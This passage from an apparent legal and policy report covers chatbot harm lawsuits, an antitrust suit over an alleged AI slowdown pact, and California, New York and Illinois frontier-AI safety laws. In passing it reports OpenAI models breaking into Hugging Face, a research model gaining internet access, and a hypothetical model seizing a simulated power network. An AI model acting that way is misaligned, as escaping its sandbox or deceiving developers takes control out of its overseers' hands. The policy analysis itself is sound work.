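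## Lawsuits against developers over harm and over an alleged slowdown agreement

Without an approval law, the people most likely to sue a developer are those who say a model has already hurt them. Daniel Lyons argues that developers can decide for themselves what to release, because he expects courts to make them pay for their mistakes in such lawsuits. Families and nine states have now sued over chatbots. Most of the cases concern suicides and other injuries to individual users, which are very different from an attack on a power grid, but they give some idea of how fast courts move and what they are willing to order.

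### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent case was about Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, started using it in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and also Google, which had supplied technology for the app.

She made two kinds of claim that recur in most later cases. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which can include failing to test. In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused the injury, no matter how careful the company was. Strict liability covers products but generally not services, so developers prefer to call a chatbot a service.

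Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, but not for claims that arose from ideas its characters expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway replied that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted in Courthouse News. She said only that she was not prepared to call them speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Courthouse News wrongly reports that she held the words are not speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

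Judge Conway's ruling on Google is more relevant to safety testing. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch an earlier version of the technology, and its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. She held that this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she could not yet consider anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem. A company that holds back a model and records its reasons may therefore create evidence for a future plaintiff. She also held that Google might be liable as a component manufacturer, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025).

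The family settled, and the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's earlier statements about speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

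In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). At a July hearing, lawyers said the number could soon reach 50 or more, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, fifteen months after the Raines sued, OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. There were then 33 cases, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court decides it is a service, the families will still have their negligence claims, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

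Other suits concern violence against third parties. A federal judge refused in April to halt a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the same shooting has told the court that free speech is no defence.

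AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, most injury claims against developers will fail unless the plaintiff can show unlawful incitement to violence. No appeals court has settled whether the output is protected, and the paper's author isn't neutral on the question, having long held that it is.

Judge Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas would also make it harder for victims of a cyberattack to sue the developer. A missing age check is clearly a defect in an app. But if a model writes an exploit for a criminal, the harm comes from what the model wrote, and the developer will say that this counts as protected ideas. The victim could reasonably answer that working code is closer to a tool than an idea, but liability would still be least certain for the abilities that most worry safety testers.

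### The suits by Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The negligence claim is partly that OpenAI "failed to adequately test the safety of ChatGPT", and the gross negligence claim is partly that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Florida also argues that OpenAI would have had a safer design if it had followed its own scientists' advice on testing.

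Florida wants damages and a permanent injunction against deceptive practices. It also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. Although the state does not expressly ask for a model to be withdrawn or tested, it does ask the court to declare the sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to remove whatever caused the nuisance, which might mean anything from adding a warning to switching off a feature across the state.

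Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $1 million if the court counted a hundred misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted a million misled users, a significant sum even for a company that Florida values at over $850 billion.

OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). A subpoena can force a company to hand over test results it would not otherwise have published, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model.

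On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main claim is again that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing, and of abandoning a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

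The October suits go further than Florida's because they came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a court could end up supervising OpenAI's internal testing. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A consumer-protection court will probably find the claims about medical advice easier to deal with.

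OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives more of the statement and notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right that a judgment against it would not bind Google or Anthropic. Similarly, Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026 resolved claims by nearly every state over teenagers and social media, about three years after the states began suing, but its safety measures applied only to Meta.

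### What judges have ordered so far

No American court is known to have ordered a developer to withdraw, retrain or test a model. The closest order concerns a single user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it again to plan threats. Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that she had asked for broader orders, including that OpenAI stop offering therapy through ChatGPT and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions.

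On 26 March 2026 an Amsterdam court went further and ordered the companies behind the chatbot Grok to stop generating and distributing images that undress real people living in the Netherlands. xAI had given Grok an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, and people had used it on photographs to make such images. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Offlimits (2026) says the order amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives.

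The judge also told xAI not to offer Grok on the social network X while it was in breach, as Shepparton News reports. This conditional withdrawal order came within three months of the feature's launch. The penalty is less impressive, because a rich developer could afford to pay it and carry on. It is €100,000 a day for each of three companies, and PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) gives a cap of €10 million per company, which each would reach after 100 days.

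The Grok case was unusually well suited to an injunction. The harm had already happened, anyone could demonstrate it, and the court could forbid one kind of output without judging the rest of the model. A plaintiff who wanted to stop a release would usually have to show that a model nobody outside the company has used is likely to cause serious harm, and only the developer would have the evidence. In an American federal court, a private plaintiff would also have to show that the harm threatened them in particular, and soon. A person who merely fears that someone will use the next model to attack a hospital can't show that.

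State officials can enforce their consumer laws without showing a personal injury, but they too have mostly acted after the fact. In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They asked it to stop certain tests until it could show they were safe. In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its first training pause, citing the break-in and its own evidence about Astra. The states had asked for something close to a safety review, but they had no order they could enforce.

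### Liability as a substitute for approval

Lyons's argument is strongest for cases that a licensing system would handle poorly. Licensing usually covers models above some threshold and takes effect at release. Negligence law has no threshold, and it can apply to a model that a company uses only internally if the model injures an outsider. A developer that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to look for the danger first, without waiting for an official to design the right test. An insurer could add to the pressure by charging careless developers more.

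A developer that refuses to test also risks liability, because a court can treat the failure to test as negligence in itself. In California, a manufacturer must warn about the risks it knew about and those it could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change developers' behaviour. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and a year later it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, while still defending the Garcia case. Public criticism and the threat of legislation probably contributed too. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of OpenAI's protections for teenagers don't work as intended. Still, the companies made these changes even though no one had the power to refuse them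 a licence.

Liability gives developers less incentive to test when victims seldom win. Suppose a test would cost $5 million and prevent $40 million in expected harm. Society should want the developer to run it. But if victims would recover their losses only one time in ten, the test would save the developer just $4 million in damages, so running it would lose the developer $1 million. Courts could correct this by awarding ten times the loss in the cases that victims win. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would allow just enough if victims win one time in ten but too little if they win one time in fifty.

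Victims of serious misuse might well win fewer than one case in ten. OpenAI can dispute causation even in Raine, where both sides have the full record of the conversations. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and if the attacker ran open weights on a private computer, nobody will have a record. When victims could not tell whose pills had injured them, California courts have sometimes let them sue every maker of the drug in proportion to its market share. That approach requires the products to be more or less interchangeable, and a developer could easily show that its model's abilities and safeguards differed from those of its rivals.

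Some harms have no obvious victim to bring a case. If a model makes fraud slightly easier everywhere, millions of people each lose a little and few know why. A state can sue on behalf of the public, as Florida has, but it still has to connect the losses to a particular company. Congress could make some of these cases easier to win. A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

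Compulsory insurance would help with harms that cost more than the developer is worth, but only up to the limit of the policy. It would not help with a disaster too big for any insurer. Someone would also need legal authority to stop an uninsured developer from releasing its model.

Court delays matter more in this industry than in most. A judgment in 2028 about a model from 2025 may teach developers something general about safe design, but they will have retired the model long before then. With open weights, the threat of damages can prevent harm only if it influences the developer before publication.

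Another difficulty, shown by Google's position in Garcia, is that a company's lawyers may advise employees to write fewer warnings if a jury can use them against the company. The duty to discover dangers still gives the company a reason to test, but perhaps not to keep a candid record or share it with a rival. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the tests and protecting honest reports from use in court, but that would make it harder for victims to prove their cases.

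Liability therefore works best for harms like those now before the courts, which happen repeatedly to identifiable people whom the company can afford to compensate. For these harms, it may well work better than having an official examine a model for 30 days. For a rare disaster caused by a third party, liability makes a developer somewhat more cautious, but not enough to remove the need for a decision before release.

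### The alleged slowdown agreement

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

Most of the alleged coordination happened publicly on one day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that safety could catch up. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed that day. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive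 pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone. Anthropic could lawfully withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could lawfully pause its training for two weeks. If the two companies had agreed to pause together, the pause could have been illegal, even though their customers might have noticed no difference. A customer who proves such a violation can recover three times the loss.

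The subscribers accept this distinction. They object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut," but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The subscribers must first prove that there was an agreement. It doesn't have to be written or secret, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that it isn't enough for rivals to behave alike. Four executives who endorse the same idea on the same day have done more than that. Still, the subscribers need to show that the executives committed to act together, not merely that they agreed it would be wise. OpenAI paused training eight days after the essay, but it had its own reason, because a research model had gained internet access. Its release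 of GPT-6.2 Astra in November does not look much like a slowdown, although the subscribers could argue that the model would otherwise have come sooner. They would also have to estimate the value of features that nobody has built.

If plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will have trouble defending it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule by a society of professional engineers that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that defended a slowdown agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

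Cooperation on safety is usually easier to defend when each company remains free to decide when to release a model. Courts normally weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition. The proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, for example, helps companies describe a danger without requiring any of them to delay a release. Agreeing not to release any model above a certain score would be riskier.

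### Petitioning, waivers and section 708

Companies may jointly ask the government for a law restricting their own industry, even if the law would also hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this protection, known as the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, in the 1960s. It should cover the July statement and much of Amodei's essay, but it would not cover a private agreement to slow down until the government acts. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to lobby for more money, but the boycott they used to get it was illegal.

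Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, as Huamani's Associated Press report also records. He is right about most safety work, since a company can test a model or repair a safeguard without its rivals' agreement. But a waiver matters most for a pause that a company would accept only if its competitors did too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their safety promises because a rival might not keep similar ones.

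Congress could write an exemption for safety talks, but that might also protect companies that want to keep prices up or shut out a newcomer. Guidance from regulators would be more cautious, though it would not have stopped the September lawsuit. The Justice Department can say that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but its view does not bind a judge or prevent customers from suing.

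The government already has a way to grant immunity. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president, after finding a possible direct threat to national defence, invite companies to form a voluntary agreement to help meet it. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and federal officials supervise the meetings. A company that is sued can use the agreement as a defence if it kept to the terms and was not trying to evade antitrust law. An agreement lasts up to five years. The government used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

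The section is much better suited to a joint pause than the rest of the Act is to banning a release. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to hold back models that can attack power companies might plausibly qualify. An agreement to slow AI research in general would be harder to fit under that definition. The administration would also have to want the pause, and approval could take longer than the few weeks in which a pause would be most useful.

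A section 708 agreement would bind only the companies that joined it. A company that stayed out could keep releasing models and take customers from the members, giving them a reason to leave. Congress could instead require every developer to wait for the same tests. Companies obeying that law would need no antitrust immunity, because they would not be acting on an agreement with one another.

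## California, New York and Illinois: duties to disclose and be audited

California and New York have each come close to having a working law against releasing dangerous models. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one in December 2025 but replaced it about three months later. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

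### SB 1047's ban on release

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

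The ban also covered internal deployment, so a developer could train and test a dangerous model but could not use it in the company's own operations. This made the bill broader than most proposals for a veto.

Under the bill, before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down completely and had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to test for critical harms and keep records of the tests detailed enough for someone else to repeat them. The bill also required annual audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

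SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model, and their signed statement of compliance would have been due up to 30 days after release. But the state's attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked a judge for an injunction. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

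The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so a judge would have had to use test results and expert witnesses to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. It did list some evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similar models.

### Newsom's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's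 most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

The objection about size is reasonable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar one about training compute, but it supports changing the threshold more than dropping the ban. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. Concern about size therefore can't explain why he rejected the earlier bill and accepted SB 53, which required much less of developers.

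Newsom's point about where a model is used works well for ordinary harms, since an error matters more in a hospital than in a video game. It works less well for a model that can attack a power grid, because an attacker can use it from any account. Newsom still wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach.

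### SB 53

The experts reported in June 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

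- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than the release, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
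- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish a much simpler report with each model. No frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a danger. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold.

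A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires developers to describe how they handle such risks but sets no limit on acceptable risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach". It also lists provisions that legislators removed to meet objections, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill.

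SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework says that it will hold back a model with a certain ability, releasing that model now breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework, and its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. It can also weaken the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore relax a threshold and release a model the next day, before explaining the change. It would still have to be careful, because the report it publishes at release must describe how it followed the framework.

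Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the 10^26 threshold, but a large company would still not have to publish a risk report for a dangerous model trained with less computing than that.

### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing some models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. As in SB 1047, deployment included a company's own use of the model for anything other than developing or testing it or complying with the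 law. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates her signature to 19 December 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) says she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53 and has the same computing and revenue thresholds. It removed the ban and the injunction clause and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

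The original act was due to take effect around 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On paper, New York seems to have had a ban on releasing dangerous models for about a week, though nobody is known to have tried to enforce it.

New York's final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is somewhat stronger than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive the reports. Developers need the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, so it could ask for better information without going back to the legislature.

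In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only matters such as the company's address, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles licensing, but the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

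Two New York State Senate bills would go further. One, which reached a committee in May 2026, would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's *S 10456*. That would address the main weakness of these laws, which is that companies can set their own risk limits without meeting any minimum standard. The other bill would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a company had followed its framework and whether its redactions were justified.

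### Illinois's audits

Illinois was the first state to require such checks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same large developers as the other two laws. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish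 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which is both Anthropic's customer and its paid evaluator, could audit Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and does not decide whether a model is safe. The law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves buyers to judge those risks. It also points out that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. An auditor with access to internal records could find a breach of the framework that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice, and the attorney general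 could then seek a penalty.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report problems to the state and who checks what the companies say.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
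| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
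| Express power to stop a release for safety reasons | None | None | None |

### Injunctions under other state laws

California's SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its protections for whistleblowers. If a company fired an engineer for reporting a danger, a judge could order it to reinstate the engineer, but not to withdraw the model. The New York and Illinois laws don't provide for injunctions to enforce a developer's safety duties.

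Older, more general laws might fill part of the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against business practices that break other laws, and New York's attorney general has a similar power against repeated or persistent illegality. If a developer released a model that its framework forbade it to release, a court order to follow the framework would in effect require the developer to withdraw the model.

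Nobody is known to have tried this. The developer could argue that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy, and in New York the attorney general would also have to show more than one isolated violation. The developer might also be able to end the case by amending its framework. This route is therefore useful mostly against a developer that has made a clear promise and doesn't want to be seen withdrawing it.

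### A dangerous model that the framework permits

Suppose that in February 2027 a company covered by all three laws tests a new hosted model, which takes over a simulated power company's network in most of its attempts. The company's framework permits release if a competitor already sells a model nearly as capable, and one does. The company releases the model on 1 March.

California's Office of Emergency Services might already have a confidential summary of the risks of using the model internally, but it has no power to act on it. On 1 March the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. The attorney general has no case under SB 53 if that summary is honest. If the company conceals the results, the state can sue for up to $1 million, but the model can stay on sale during the case.

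New York could do much the same. Its new office could write a rule requiring more information about future releases, but the rule would not affect this one. If the model later caused a critical safety incident, the company would have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

The Illinois duty to publish a report at release has no separate starting date, so it probably applies in March 2027, although the framework the report is supposed to refer to isn't compulsory until 2028. The first audit would also come in 2028 at the earliest. If it covered this release, the auditor would find that the company had followed its framework.

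If the release had violated the developer's framework, California and New York could sue as soon as they found out, but Illinois could not enforce a framework until 2028. Each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount the developer might earn back within hours if the model were successful.

Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, an attorney general could have asked a judge to suspend the model because its risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's framework allowed. The company would have answered that its rival's model already posed nearly the same danger, and it might have won. But a judge would have considered whether the risk was unreasonable, and none of the present laws requires anyone outside the company to do that.

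SB 1047 would not have required developers to send their test results to the state before a release, so the attorney general might have learned of a danger only afterwards. That would have been soon enough to suspend a hosted model but too late to recall published weights. SB 53 has the same problem, because a developer can publish its risk report at the same time as the weights.

### Enforcement in California

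Only California's law was in force in 2026, and no developer is known to have paid a penalty under it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity can benefit the developer that wrote the framework and make it hard to enforce, since a court would have to decide what the company had promised before it could find a violation.

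In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called this a mistake. The break-in fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

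During SB 53's passage, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. SB 1047 would also have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The first RAISE Act had a similar category, which New York dropped in the March amendment. Illinois adopted California's narrower definition in the same month as the break-in. A state that wants warning of a disaster needs reports of near misses, so these definitions may be the most useful part of the laws to change.

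California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena may reveal that OpenAI made a false statement or failed to follow its own safety framework, both of which SB 53 punishes.

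Bonta has since joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will also matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law's text, including the definition that did not cover the break-in.

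### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy and has tried to discourage states from writing their own. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

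An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can override one, and some of the federal bills would, but unless it does, the task force that the Justice Department set up in January 2026 has to persuade a judge to block a state law. In April the department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Neither the task force nor any developer is known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

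The government could argue that these laws burden trade between states, because a developer in Texas has to follow California's rules to sell in California. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The government would also struggle to argue that federal law already covers the subject, because the federal review of new models is voluntary and the order that created it imposes no duties on developers that could conflict with a state's.

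Free speech is probably the more serious objection, because these laws compel companies to write and publish their opinions about risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online businesses assess and report how their services might harm children. The judges thought the law pushed companies to act as censors. California could answer that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not whether children should see particular material. The states' laws also allow developers to redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety.

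A developer would be the obvious party to bring that claim, but two of the largest have supported some of these laws. They may prefer three similar disclosure laws to a stricter one, or expect Congress to replace all three. A smaller company, or one that doesn't want to publish its test results, could still sue once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

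## The European Union and China: statutory powers over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to take a model off the European market, which no American state law provides for. In China, a developer must pass a review by the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public. The review is mainly about political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass it easily and still be very good at breaking into computers.

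### The AI Act's rules for the largest models

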